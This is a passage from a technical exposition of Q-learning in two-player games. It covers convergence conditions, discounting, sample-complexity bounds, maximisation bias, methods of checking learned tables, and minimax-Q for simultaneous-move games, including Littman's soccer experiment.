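Q(wait) = γ · max(1, Q(wait)).

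If γ = 1, every number from 1 upwards is a solution. If a program's entry for "wait" starts at 5, the program computes a target of 5 at every update and never corrects the entry. Because 5 is more than the reward of 1 for "stop", the program keeps waiting and receives nothing.

If γ = 0.9, the only solution is 0.9. With a step size of 1, an entry of 5 falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and reaches 0.9 at the 17th update.

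Without a discount, even the correct values can be misleading. At γ = 1, the true value of "wait" is 1, since the player can wait once and then stop. The two moves therefore tie, and a player who always breaks the tie in favour of "wait" never collects the reward of 1.

Discounting isn't necessary if the game is certain to end, because that certainty limits the total payoff as a discount would. Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension of their theorem to γ = 1 for this case. Chang and Bansal prove convergence for a decision-maker who tries to reach a target state, if no policy can postpone the end forever.

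In their proof, the expected length of play replaces the discount factor. Let T be the longest possible expected length of play from a given state, in moves. After one move, the expected remaining length is at most T − 1. If the error in every state is at most E times that state's T, an exact backup reduces the error to at most E(T − 1), which is 1 − 1/T times the old bound. In tic-tac-toe, T is at most 9, so this factor is at most 8/9, and the errors shrink about as they would with γ = 0.89. If a player can keep the game going forever, T has no upper limit and the argument fails.

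A game that can go on forever may still have a single solution if endless play leads to an infinite loss. For example, if each "wait" has a reward of −0.1 and γ = 1, the equation becomes Q(wait) = −0.1 + max(1, Q(wait)), and its only solution is 0.9. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (Yu, 2014) proves convergence for two-player zero-sum games that meet two conditions. Each player must have a policy that prevents an infinite loss, and any pair of policies that might never end the game must give one player an infinite loss from some starting state. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Yu describes a game that does not meet them, in which every payoff is 0, including the payoff for waiting, and the equation still has a single solution.

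### Repeated positions

In games such as chess, players can return to an earlier position without penalty, so the "wait" problem can arise between two players. Suppose Max can end the game for a payoff of 1 or pass. If Max passes, Min can end the game with a payoff of 2 to Max or pass back. If both players pass forever, the payoff is 0. The value is 1, because Min will always pass back and Max does best to end the game at some point.

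With γ = 1, the value V of Max's position and the value W of Min's position must satisfy

V = max(1, W) and W = min(2, V).

Any pair with V = W between 1 and 2 is a solution. If all entries start at 0, the ply-by-ply table converges to the correct value of 1, but if they all start at 3, it converges to 2. With γ = 0.9, the only solution is V = 1 and W = 0.9, and the table converges to it from any starting entries.

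*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) studies games in which Max tries to reach a target and the value is the probability of succeeding. It explains that exact value iteration approaches the true values from below if it starts at 0 everywhere except the target. If it starts too high, it can stop at a solution larger than the true value.

Starting at 0 is less reliable for a learning program, because noise can push an entry too high. In the single-player game, suppose "stop" gives a reward of 0 or 2 on a coin flip instead of always giving 1, and the step size is 1/n. If the program first tries "stop" and receives 2, then tries "wait", both entries become 2. The entry for "stop" later falls towards 1, but the entry for "wait" can't fall, because its target is the larger of the two entries. The program therefore ends up rating "wait" above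 "stop", even though waiting gives no reward.

With only one decision-maker, a program can merge the states of a loop into one and keep only the moves that lead out. Azeem and colleagues note that this doesn't work with two players, because states in the same loop can have different values. *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* (2020) explains that early algorithms for these games assumed that play would stop. Any other game can be converted into one that stops, and the value of the original game can be recovered from the converted one.

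A rule that ends the game after repetitions also works, but only if the state records them. In chess, a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. The pieces on the board don't show whether this is the first or third occurrence, so the state must also include the relevant history. A simpler option is to declare a draw after a fixed number of plies and add the number of remaining plies to the state. With a limit of 100 plies, the table can need up to 100 times as many entries, but no state can recur.

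### Summaries that do not enlarge differences

The proof also requires the summary of the next state's entries to be a non-expansion, meaning it never enlarges errors. The Boltzmann-weighted average doesn't meet this requirement, and a table that uses it can have several possible limits even with discounting.

Suppose "stop" gives a reward of 0, "wait" gives a reward of 0.3 and returns to the same state, and γ = 0.95. With a maximum, the only solution is Q(wait) = 6, the value of waiting forever. With a Boltzmann average, which weights each move's value x in proportion to eˣ, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.96, 2.62 and 5.61. If the entry for "wait" starts below 2.62, it moves towards 0.96, and if it starts above 2.62, it moves towards 5.61. The final value therefore depends on an arbitrary starting entry, even though the program keeps updating both moves forever and there is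 no noise.

This problem concerns only the target. A program can use the same exponential weights as probabilities for *choosing* moves, as Anderson and colleagues do in some of their Atlatl training. The target then still uses the correct maximum or minimum, and the weights affect only which entries get updated.

### Rules that stay the same

The proof assumes that the expected payoff and transition probabilities of a move depend only on the state and the move, not on when the move is made. If they change once and then stay fixed, the table can still converge, but old results may slow it down. Suppose a move pays 0 in its first 100 plays and 10 from then on. With step size 1/n, the entry is 5 after 200 plays and reaches 9 only after 1,000. With a constant step size of 0.5, it passes 9 four plays after the change.

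If the changes continue, the table may never converge. For example, a move might give a reward of 10 once, then 0 ten times, then 10 a hundred times, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last. With step size 1/n, the entry keeps swinging between about 9.1 and 0.9.

An opponent who is also learning can violate this condition in plain Q-learning. With the ply-by-ply update, fixed game rules are enough to satisfy it, because the correct values don't depend on Min's policy.

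A state that leaves out relevant information has a similar effect. In chess, the right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved before. If two situations look the same on the board but a move is worth 10 in one and 0 in the other, a table indexed only by the board has one entry for both. That entry averages the two values, weighted by how often each situation comes up, so it changes as the program's play changes.

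### The same discount factor in both calculations

A table trained with γ = 0.9 converges to the minimax values for γ = 0.9. These may differ from the undiscounted values even when there is no learning error. In tic-tac-toe, a move that forces a win on X's next turn has an undiscounted value of 1. With γ = 0.9 per ply, its correct entry is 0.81, because the win comes two plies later.

The discount can also change which move is best. Suppose Max can take a payoff of 3 now or force a payoff of 4 that arrives four plies later. Without discounting, the second option is better. With γ = 0.9, it is worth only 4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 2.62, so Max should take the 3. The best move changes at γ ≈ 0.93.

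This kind of reversal can't turn a win into a draw or a loss if the only payoffs are 1, 0 and −1 at the end of the game and there are no chance events. A player who can force a win in a known number of plies can still force a positive discounted payoff. If neither side can force a win, each can prevent a negative payoff, so the value is 0. Discounting therefore keeps the sign of every minimax value. Among moves that lead to the same result, it favours quicker wins and slower losses. The same holds for games with repeated positions if endless play counts as a draw, so a discount can remove the false solutions without changing who wins.

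A very low γ still causes practical problems. The first player in Connect Four wins on the 41st ply against the best defence. With γ = 0.9, the opening is worth 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, so a small error in the table could make the win look like a draw. With γ = 0.99, the opening is worth about 0.67.

In games with chance events, discounting can also change the sign of a move's value. Suppose a move loses at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise leads to a win four plies later. Its undiscounted value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With γ = 0.9, its value is 0.6 × 0.9⁴ − 0.4, or about −0.006, so a player would choose a certain draw instead.

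## How many games it takes, and how to check the table

The convergence theorems guarantee that Q-learning eventually approaches the correct values, but they don't bound the number of games this takes. A small game without dice takes far less computation to solve exactly than to learn from play.

### Sampling compared with exact solution

A game without dice has 3⁶ = 729 lines of play if every state has 3 moves, every game lasts 6 plies and no position can arise in two ways. A complete table for this game has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 entries, and backward induction fills it in 1,092 updates.

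Now suppose a program learns from games in which both players move at random. Each game follows one of the 729 lines with equal probability. When k lines are still unseen, the next new one takes 729/k games on average, so seeing them all takes

729 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/729) ≈ 5,200 games,

or about 31,000 moves. Half the lines come up in the first 500 games or so, while the last one alone takes 729 games on average. If the program uses a step size of 1 and updates each game's entries from last to first, the table is exact as soon as the last line has come up.

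Most of those games repeat lines the program has already played. A program that counts its visits and always makes the least-played move in each state follows a new line every time, so it finishes in 729 games. If only the value of the opening matters, alpha-beta pruning can find it from as few as 53 final positions.

In tic-tac-toe, many lines share positions, but some positions are much rarer than others. Under random play, each possible sixth or seventh move from a given position has a 1 in 5,040 chance of coming up in a game. These moves account for 8,676 of the table's 16,167 entries. The expected number of entries still at their starting values is:

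| Random games played | Entries never visited | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 4,500 | 28% |
| 10,000 | about 1,500 | 9% |
| 30,000 | about 24 | 0.15% |

Visiting every entry at least once takes roughly 50,000 games, while backward induction needs 16,167 updates.

Sampling is still the better choice in three situations. The first is when the program doesn't have the rules and can only play.

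The second is when moves have many random outcomes. If a 20-sided die follows every move in the six-ply game, there are 60⁶ lines, or about 47 billion. But 400 games are enough to estimate the average result of two fixed policies with a standard error of at most 0.05, if payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The number of games needed doesn't depend on how many sides the die has. Finding the *best* policies takes more games, because the program must also compare moves.

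The third is when much of the tree doesn't affect good play. In Anderson and colleagues' Atlatl experiment, described earlier, the program found policies that held up against the 16 chosen opponents even though most of the game's states never came up in training.

### How step sizes affect the speed

The step size 1/n meets the conditions for convergence, but convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose a state has a single move that gives no reward and returns to the same state, with γ = 0.9. The true value is 0, and the entry starts at 1. Each target is 0.9 times the current entry, so the nth update multiplies the entry by 1 − 0.1/n. The entry is still about 0.47 after 1,000 updates and 0.23 after a million. Reaching 0.01 takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ updates, compared with about 7,600 for a step size of 1/n^0.7 and 90 for a constant step size of 0.5.

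The entry in this example shrinks like 1/n^(1−γ). Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, a 1997 conference paper, proves a similar bound for whole tables. The program draws state-move pairs independently from a fixed distribution, and R is the probability of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common. With step size 1/n and γ above 1/2, the error after t updates is then at most of order

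1/t^(R(1−γ)) if R(1−γ) is below 1/2, and √(log log t / t) otherwise.

With γ = 0.9 and all pairs equally likely, the exponent is 0.1, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many updates. If the rarest pair comes up half as often as the most common, halving the bound takes about a million times as many. Szepesvari points out that a model-based program, which estimates the payoffs and probabilities by simple averages, achieves the faster rate for any discount, so it needs about four times as much data to halve its error.

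*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that the step size affects how quickly the amount of training needed grows with the *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of moves over which future payoffs matter. The growth is exponential for step size 1/n, which a simple example proves is unavoidable, but only polynomial for step size 1/n^ω with ω between 1/2 and 1. A larger ω averages out noise better but takes longer to erase the starting values. In the paper's bound, ω = 4/5 is the best compromise for long horizons.

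Games that must end can have the same problem without any discount, as in the earlier game of three forced moves. With nine forced moves and a step size of 1/n, the opening entry is only about 0.32 after 1,000 plays and 0.96 after a million. With a constant step size of 0.5, it passes 0.99 after 30 plays. Updating in reverse order avoids the delay.

### How much data random outcomes require

When outcomes are random, even a well-chosen step size can't avoid the need to average many samples. The simplest case to analyse is one in which every round supplies a fresh random outcome for every entry and the program updates the whole table at once. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, prove that, with high probability, every entry is within ε of its true value after a total number of samples of order

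SA / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²).

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of moves in each state, and the payoff for each move lies between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. For a table with 16,167 entries, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ samples. Tic-tac-toe has no random outcomes, so 145,503 updates with a step size of 1 are enough for a table of that size.

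The bound holds for a suitable constant step size, of order (1−γ)³ε², and also for a step size that shrinks roughly like 1/(1 + (1−γ)t). Because t is multiplied by 1−γ, the steps stay large for longer than they would with a step size of 1/t, which avoids the need for exponentially many updates.

Li and colleagues also construct a problem with four states and two moves in which Q-learning needs a number of rounds of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²), so a better proof could not lower the fourth power in general. If every state has only one move, there is no maximum to take and the power falls to three. Model-based methods and a modified Q-learning method that reduces the variance of its targets achieve the third power even with several moves. At γ = 0.99, the extra power multiplies the number of rounds by about 100.

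The title of that paper uses "minimax optimal" in a statistical sense, unrelated to the minimax value of a game. A learning method is minimax optimal for a class of problems if no other method needs fewer samples in the worst case. Ordinary Q-learning does not meet this standard when there are two or more moves, but its table can still converge to the minimax values of a game. Chen and colleagues describe it as an open question whether any model-free method can be statistically optimal in all cases while keeping its advantage in memory.

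These theorems concern a single decision-maker. The lower bound also holds for turn-taking games, because a one-player problem is a game in which Min never moves. Szepesvari lists alternating games among the possible extensions of the upper bounds, since the errors in those games satisfy the same kind of inequality.

### Data from one stream of play

A program that learns by playing gets its samples from one long stream of moves, so it can't request a sample for every entry, and some entries come up rarely. If μ is the long-run share of moves that go to the least-visited entry and H is the effective horizon, the main term of the bound becomes H⁴/(με²), with 1/μ replacing SA.

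If all entries came up equally often, 1/μ would equal the number of entries. In random tic-tac-toe, the average game lasts about 7.6 moves and the rarest entries each come up once in 5,040 games, so 1/μ is about 38,000. That makes the main term about 2.4 times as large as it would be with equal visits. μ is much smaller when the player seldom explores.

The stream also needs start-up moves, because it has to reach every entry before the starting values can fade. In the bound by Li and colleagues, the number of these moves is H times the *mixing time*, divided by μ. The mixing time is the number of moves until the starting position has little influence on where the stream is. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* replaces this term with the longest expected wait to get from one entry to another when the stream runs backwards, which removes the factor H. The improvement can be large.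 In a two-state example where play nearly always alternates between the states, the mixing time can be arbitrarily long, while the longest expected wait stays at 4 moves.

The same paper gives a practical rule for the step size. The program counts visits for half its budget, sets a constant step size from the smallest count, and then trains from zero on the other half. The rule doesn't require knowing μ or choosing a target accuracy in advance. But no step-size rule can avoid the start-up phase altogether, because a program can't learn about an entry it hasn't visited.

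The theorem assumes that the policy producing the moves stays fixed. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that chooses moves from its own changing table and explores less over time. The program's *regret* is the total payoff it loses during learning compared with optimal play. For a rule close to the usual exploration rate ε, the paper proves that regret over N moves grows at most roughly like N^0.9. The bound on average loss per move therefore falls like 1/N^0.1, so halving it takes a thousand times as many moves. Methods that deliberately favour little-tried moves have regret of order √N.

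### Maximisation bias

Convergence is slow partly because taking the maximum biases the estimates upward. In the earlier example, two moves were both worth 0, and each was tried once with a result of +1 or −1. The expected maximum of the two results was 0.5.

The bias grows with the number of moves and shrinks with the number of trials. For three such moves, each tried once, the expected maximum is 0.75. With 100 trials of each move, it is about 0.06 for two moves and 0.15 for ten.

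Taking the minimum on the opponent's turn biases the estimate in the other direction. If Min has two replies of this kind, each tried once, their expected minimum is −0.5. The two biases don't generally cancel. Suppose Max has two moves, Min has two replies to each, and every reply has been tried once, with +1 and −1 equally likely. Each minimum is then −1 with probability 3/4, and the larger of the two averages −0.125. If Max also has two moves after each reply, and each of those has been tried once instead, the average is about +0.62. The ply closest to the random payoffs strongly influences the direction of the error.

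Plain Q-learning takes only maximums, so noise tends to push its values up. Its values also converge to best-response values, which are never below the minimax values. An entry that is too high could therefore reflect noise, an imperfect opponent or both. Playing more games with smaller steps reduces the error from noise but not the error from the opponent.

Overestimates can also last longer than underestimates. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives an example with one state and two moves. Both moves give no reward and return to the same state, so their true values are 0. The program updates the first move's entry nine times as often as the second's, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.05. The first entry starts at −20 and the second at 1. If each update has its average effect, the underestimate is gone after 69 updates, but the overestimate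 has fallen only to about 0.97 and takes nearly 1,400 updates to halve.

This happens because the maximum selects the higher entry, so both targets are computed from it. Each target is 0.9 times the higher entry, which puts it far above the low entry but only slightly below the high one. On Min's turn, the minimum selects the lower entry, so underestimates persist instead. Lee proves separate upper bounds for the two kinds of error, and the bound for overestimates shrinks more slowly. Because these are only upper bounds, overestimates need not last longer in every run.

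### An early experiment with three small games

In *Assessing the Potential of Classical Q-learning in General Game Playing*, Wang, Emmerich and Plaat (2018) tested tabular Q-learning in a system that gives programs the rules of different games in a common language. The program used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 and trained against a random player. Its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0 during training, after which it played half as many games without exploring. The researchers ran each tic-tac-toe setting five times.

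| Training games | Games won against the random player |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 55% |
| 10,000 | about 80% |
| 20,000 | about 86% |
| 30,000 to 50,000 | about 86.5% |

The runs with 5,000 training games varied the most, and an early version of *Monte Carlo Q-learning for General Game Playing* (Wang, Emmerich and Plaat, 2018) reports 81.6 per cent for that setting. The low figures at the top of the table are therefore less certain than the plateau at the bottom.

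After 30,000 games, the program's final win rate was 4 percentage points higher with fading exploration than with a constant exploration rate of 0.1, and 7 points higher than with a constant rate of 0.2. When the program met a position with no entry in its table, it moved at random. Replacing those random moves with a 50-millisecond search raised the final win rate to at least 87.5 per cent.

The win rate also levelled off in Hex on a 3×3 board, with 50,000 training games, and in Connect Four on a 4×4 board, with 80,000. On 4×4 and 5×5 tic-tac-toe boards, where three in a row still won, the program did worse and had not converged after 50,000 games. *Searching by learning*, Wang's later dissertation, concludes that tabular Q-learning works in this setting but converges slowly and needs a lot of computing resources for complex games.

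The published update always uses the highest entry for the next state s′, but neither 2018 paper specifies whose turn it is in s′. If it is the program's turn, the method is plain Q-learning, and if it is the opponent's, the method has the misplaced maximum described earlier. Either way, it doesn't learn minimax values, because it never takes a minimum over the opponent's replies.

A high win rate against a random player is no evidence that the table holds minimax values. In the example game, R scores better against a random Min than the minimax move L does. Random opponents also seldom find the reply that punishes a mistake. If only one of six replies refutes a move, a random player misses it five times out of six. The win rate also depends only on which moves the program picks, so doubling every entry in the table would make the values wrong without changing any results.

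The trained table did much worse against a stronger player. In *Monte Carlo Q-learning for General Game Playing*, it also played 100 games of tic-tac-toe against a program using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by building a tree from simulated games. That program played perfectly with 10 seconds to search, and it won all 100 games. A player with correct values never loses at tic-tac-toe, so the table's values were not all correct. The search program also won 99.5 per cent of its games against the random player, so the table was not a best response to random play either.

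### Checks that can reveal wrong values

**Largest error.** If an *oracle*, a solver that returns exact minimax values, is available, the most direct check is to compare every table entry with the true value for the same discount factor. If the largest difference is E, the true value of the move the program picks is at most 2E below that of the best move, because the table may overestimate the picked move by up to E and underestimate the best one by up to E. Without discounting, a program that makes k moves in a game therefore scores at most 2kE below the minimax value against any opponent. In undiscounted tic-tac-toe, all true values are −1, 0 or 1, so an E below 0.5 is enough for perfect play.

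Recording the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate separately helps diagnose a table's errors. If the errors are nearly all overestimates for one player, the cause may be an imperfect training opponent or a maximum in the wrong place.

An oracle can also measure the loss per chosen move, which is the value of the best move minus the value of the chosen one. The loss can be 0 even when the table's entries are wrong. If the table has 3 for L and 2 for R, the error for R is 2, but the program still picks L and the loss is 0.

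In a game without dice or discounting, these losses explain the whole result:

Max's payoff = minimax value − total of Max's losses + total of Min's losses.

For example, if Max plays L and Min answers b, Min's loss is 5 − 3 = 2 and Max receives 3 − 0 + 2 = 5. A policy guarantees the minimax value if it has no loss in any position it can reach against any opponent. A fixed policy playing X in tic-tac-toe can reach at most 249 positions that offer a choice of moves. Another test, which needs no oracle, is to play the policy against every possible sequence of replies. This takes at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 games.

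In larger games, playing a sample of games against a perfect opponent takes less computation than checking every position. The opponent should choose at random among equally good moves, because otherwise the games may all repeat the same few sequences of moves. If the program loses none of 300 such games, its true loss rate against that opponent is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

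A perfect opponent still leaves part of the table untested, because it never makes an inferior move. Suppose Min can either end the game in a draw or make a mistake that should let Max win, but Max's table gives the wrong reply to that mistake, and Max loses. A perfect Min always takes the draw, so playing against it never reveals the fault.

A new program, the challenger, can look for such faults by training against the fixed policy. Because that policy no longer changes, the challenger's environment is stationary, and plain Q-learning is the right method for it. If the challenger earns more than its own minimax value on average, the fixed policy does not guarantee the minimax value. Littman used challengers of this kind in a game with simultaneous moves. A challenger that finds no weakness may not have trained well enough to find one. In a small game, dynamic programming can remove that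 doubt by computing the best response exactly.

The easiest check is to count the visits to each entry in the table and list the entries that were never visited. The counts have to be separate from the values, because in tic-tac-toe a starting value of 0 looks the same as a learned draw. The values can still be wrong when every entry has been visited, but the list shows which entries still hold their arbitrary starting values.

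**Consistency with the rules.** If the rules are available but an oracle takes too much computation, the program can compare each entry with its exact minimax backup from the current table. Let D be the largest difference found, and E the largest error relative to the true minimax values. With a discount factor γ below 1, E is at most D + γE, and therefore at most D/(1−γ). In an undiscounted game of at most h plies, E is at most hD. In tic-tac-toe, where h is 9, a D of 0.01 means that every entry is within 0.09 of its minimax value. The code for this check has to be independent of the training code, because a misplaced maximum in both would make a wrong table look consistent.

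## Games in which both players move at once

The tables so far depend on one player moving at a time. In rock, paper, scissors, both players choose before either sees the other's choice. Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

A Q-table for this game has one state and three entries. A player who always picks the highest entry makes the same move every time, so an opponent who notices can win every game. Backward induction doesn't help either. It gives −1 if we treat Max as moving first, because Min then has a winning reply to every move, and 1 if we treat Min as moving first. But a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 scores 0 on average against any opponent.

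### Mixed strategies and the value of a matrix game

A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each move, and the player draws a move at random with those probabilities. In a *matrix game*, Max picks a row and Min picks a column at the same time, and the number where they meet is the payoff to Max. For example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 |

Max is guaranteed only 0 in row 1 and 1 in row 2, so the most Max can guarantee with a single row is 1. Max can get at most 3 in column 1 and at most 2 in column 2, so the lowest limit a single column puts on Max's payoff is 2.

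Now suppose Max plays row 1 with probability p. The expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against column 1 and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against column 2. Raising p increases the first and decreases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/4. Max then averages 1.5 whichever column Min picks. Min can hold Max to 1.5 by picking each column with probability 1/2, since row 1 then averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and row 2 averages (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The *value* of the game is therefore 1.5.

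The *minimax theorem* states that in every finite matrix game, the highest expected payoff Max can guarantee with a mixed strategy equals the lowest cap Min can put on it with a mixed strategy. According to *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, John von Neumann published the first proof in 1928. Max's guarantee holds even if Min knows the probabilities in Max's strategy, as long as Min can't see which action Max draws before choosing.

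Some matrices don't require mixing. With rows (3, 5) and (0, 10), row 1 guarantees Max at least 3 and column 1 limits Max to at most 3, so both players can always play the same move.

When mixing is necessary, a table of the player's own moves can't supply the probabilities, even if its values are exact. If Min picks each column half the time in the game above, plain Q-learning's entries for both rows approach 1.5. These equal values don't show that Max should play row 1 a quarter of the time. Min can hold a program to 0 if it breaks the tie in favour of row 1, and to 1 if it settles on row 2. To find the right mixture, the program needs a payoff for every *pair* of moves.

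For larger matrices, a program can find the mixture by *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. It looks for the largest number v for which some mixed strategy averages at least v against every column. In rock, paper, scissors, the constraints are

- against rock: p(paper) − p(scissors) ≥ v;
- against paper: p(scissors) − p(rock) ≥ v;
- against scissors: p(rock) − p(paper) ≥ v.

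The left-hand sides add up to 0, so v can't exceed 0. With v = 0, the constraints force all three probabilities to be equal.

### Shapley's stochastic games

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) extended matrix games to games with many states. In each state, both players choose at once. The state and the two moves determine Max's immediate payoff and the probability of each possible next state. In the standard model, described in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019), each player learns the other's move before the next round.

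Write *a* for Max's move, *o* for Min's, and val for the value of a matrix game. The recursion is then

V(s) = val [ R(s,a,o) + γ · Σ P(s,a,o,s′) · V(s′) ],

where the matrix has a row for each a and a column for each o. Shapley's value iteration starts from any estimates of V and applies this formula to every state repeatedly.

Shapley's games had a chance of stopping at every step instead of a discount factor. Raghavan notes in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that the two are equivalent. If play continues with probability γ after each step, a payoff one step away is worth γ times its size on average.

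Raghavan works through a game with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, Max receives 3 if both players choose their first option and 1 if both choose their second, and in either case the game stays in that state. Any other pair of moves gives Max 0 and leads to the second state, where the game stays and all payoffs are 0. If v is the current estimate for the first state, the next estimate is the value of the matrix with rows (3 + 0.5v, 0) and (0, 1 + 0.5v). Starting from v = 0, the estimates are 0.75, about 0.977 and about 1.043, and they converge to about 1.070. Max's probability of choosing the first option rises from 0.25 in the first round to about 0.30 in the limit.

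The exact limit is (−4 + 2√13)/3, which is irrational even though every payoff in the game is a whole number. No finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can produce it from the game's data. In a discounted turn-taking game with rational payoffs, probabilities and discount factor, the values are always rational, so they can be calculated exactly.

The argument that each side can guarantee V(s) is much the same as for turn-taking games. In Renault's proof, Max plays an optimal mixture for the current matrix and then plays optimally in whatever game remains. With discounting, each player has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so a table can store one mixture per state.

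Without discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. Renault analyses a game that we can picture as Max trying to run past a guard, Min, who has one shot. Each round, Max waits or runs, and Min holds fire or shoots. If Max runs while Min holds fire, or Min shoots while Max waits, Max gets past and receives 1. If Max runs while Min shoots, Max receives 0. If Max waits and Min holds fire, they play another round, and if this continues forever, Max receives 0.

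Max guarantees 0.99 by running with probability 0.01 in each round. If Min ever shoots, Max is waiting with probability 0.99, and if Min never shoots, Max eventually gets past. A smaller probability gives a better guarantee, but a probability of 0 guarantees nothing, because Min can hold fire forever. Max can therefore guarantee a value as close to 1 as desired, but not 1 itself. With γ = 0.99, however, Max has an optimal policy, which is to run with probability about 0.09 in each round, and the value is about 0.91.

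Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit Mertens and Neyman with proving in 1982 that every such game has an undiscounted value, which is the limit of the discounted values. In this game the limit is 1.

### Minimax-Q

Shapley's iteration requires the payoffs and transition probabilities. Littman introduced a version that learns from play, called *minimax-Q*, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). "Markov game" is another name for a stochastic game. The table has an entry Q(s,a,o) for every state and every pair of moves. After each round, the program applies

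Q(s,a,o) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a,o) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) ],

where V(s′) is the value of the matrix of entries for s′. The program then solves the linear program for s, which gives a new V(s) and a new mixture to play there.

For example, suppose the entries for s are the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), so V(s) = 1.5. Max plays row 1, Min plays column 2, there is no immediate payoff, and the game moves to a state s′ whose entries have rows (4, 0) and (0, 4). An even mixture guarantees 2 there, so V(s′) = 2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the update goes as follows:

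1. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
2. The entry for row 1 and column 2 rises from 0 to 0.9. The other three entries stay the same.
3. The program solves the new matrix, with rows (3, 0.9) and (1, 2). The two columns give equal payoffs when 1 + 2p = 2 − 1.1p, so p = 1/3.1, or about 0.32.
4. V(s) rises from 1.5 to about 1.65, and Max now plays row 1 about 32 per cent of the time instead of 25.

**When players alternate.** If only Max has a choice in s′, the matrix has one column and its value is the largest entry. If only Min has a choice, the matrix has one row and its value is the smallest entry. Minimax-Q then becomes the ply-by-ply update and doesn't need linear programming. If a single round consists of Max's move and Min's reply, as in Littman's version of alternating play, the value is the largest of the row minimums. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), that is 1. If Min moved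 first, it would be 2. The value when both move at once is 1.5, so seeing the other player's move in advance is worth 0.5 to either player.

Minimax-Q must observe the state, both players' moves, the payoff and the next state. Unlike plain Q-learning, it needs Min's move to determine which entry to update.

The general convergence theorem covers minimax-Q because the value of a matrix game is a non-expansion. If no entry in the matrix changes by more than E, the average payoff of any mixture of rows against any column changes by at most E, and so does the best payoff the row player can guarantee, which is the game's value. Shreyas and Vijesh (2024) state in *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* that minimax-Q converges under the usual conditions on the discount and the step sizes if the players try every pair of moves in every state infinitely often.

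The main practical drawback is having to solve a linear program after every move. Littman called this "somewhat problematic" and suggested that approximate solutions might be enough, since the matrices change only slightly from one update to the next.

### Littman's soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a small soccer game on a 4 by 5 grid. Two players occupy different squares, and one has the ball. Each round, both players choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the computer carries out their moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the other player. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores a point and resets the board. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

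The best defence is to stand where the attacker wants to go. If the attacker's policy picks a single move in each state, a defender who knows the policy can block the attacker forever. In one position that Littman illustrates, the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing randomly between standing still and moving south.

Littman trained four policies, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, for one million steps each with an exploration rate of 0.2. For each algorithm, one policy trained against a random player and the other against a second learner that used the same algorithm with its own table. Littman then held the policies fixed and tested them against a random player, a hand-built policy with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and Q-learning challengers trained to beat them.

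| Policy | Games won against random player | Against hand-built policy | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The four policies performed about equally well against the random player, but their results against the challengers differed. According to Littman, this is because Q-learning searches for policies that always choose the same move in a given state, and every attack of that kind in this game has a perfect defence.

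One of the Q-learning policies that later lost every game to its challenger had the best result against the hand-built policy. Littman examined it and found that it had, by luck, learned a perfect defence against the hand-built player. The other Q-learning policy had learned an unsuitable defence, and Littman thought that a slightly different opponent could have reversed their results. The table includes only one trained policy of each kind, so the gap between the two Q-learning results, 26.1 and 76.3 per cent, is weak evidence about the training methods.

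The game is fair, so an optimal policy would break even with any challenger. The two minimax-Q policies fell short, and Littman concluded that they had not converged. The size of the table makes this plausible. The game has 760 states, from 20 × 19 arrangements of the players and two possible ball carriers. With 25 pairs of moves in each state, the table has 19,000 entries, so a million steps update each entry about 53 times on average, and rarely visited ones much less. A Q-learning table has only 3,800 entries. Littman's step size also shrank by a constant factor at every step, from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Such step sizes have a finite sum, so they would not meet the conditions for convergence even in an endless run.

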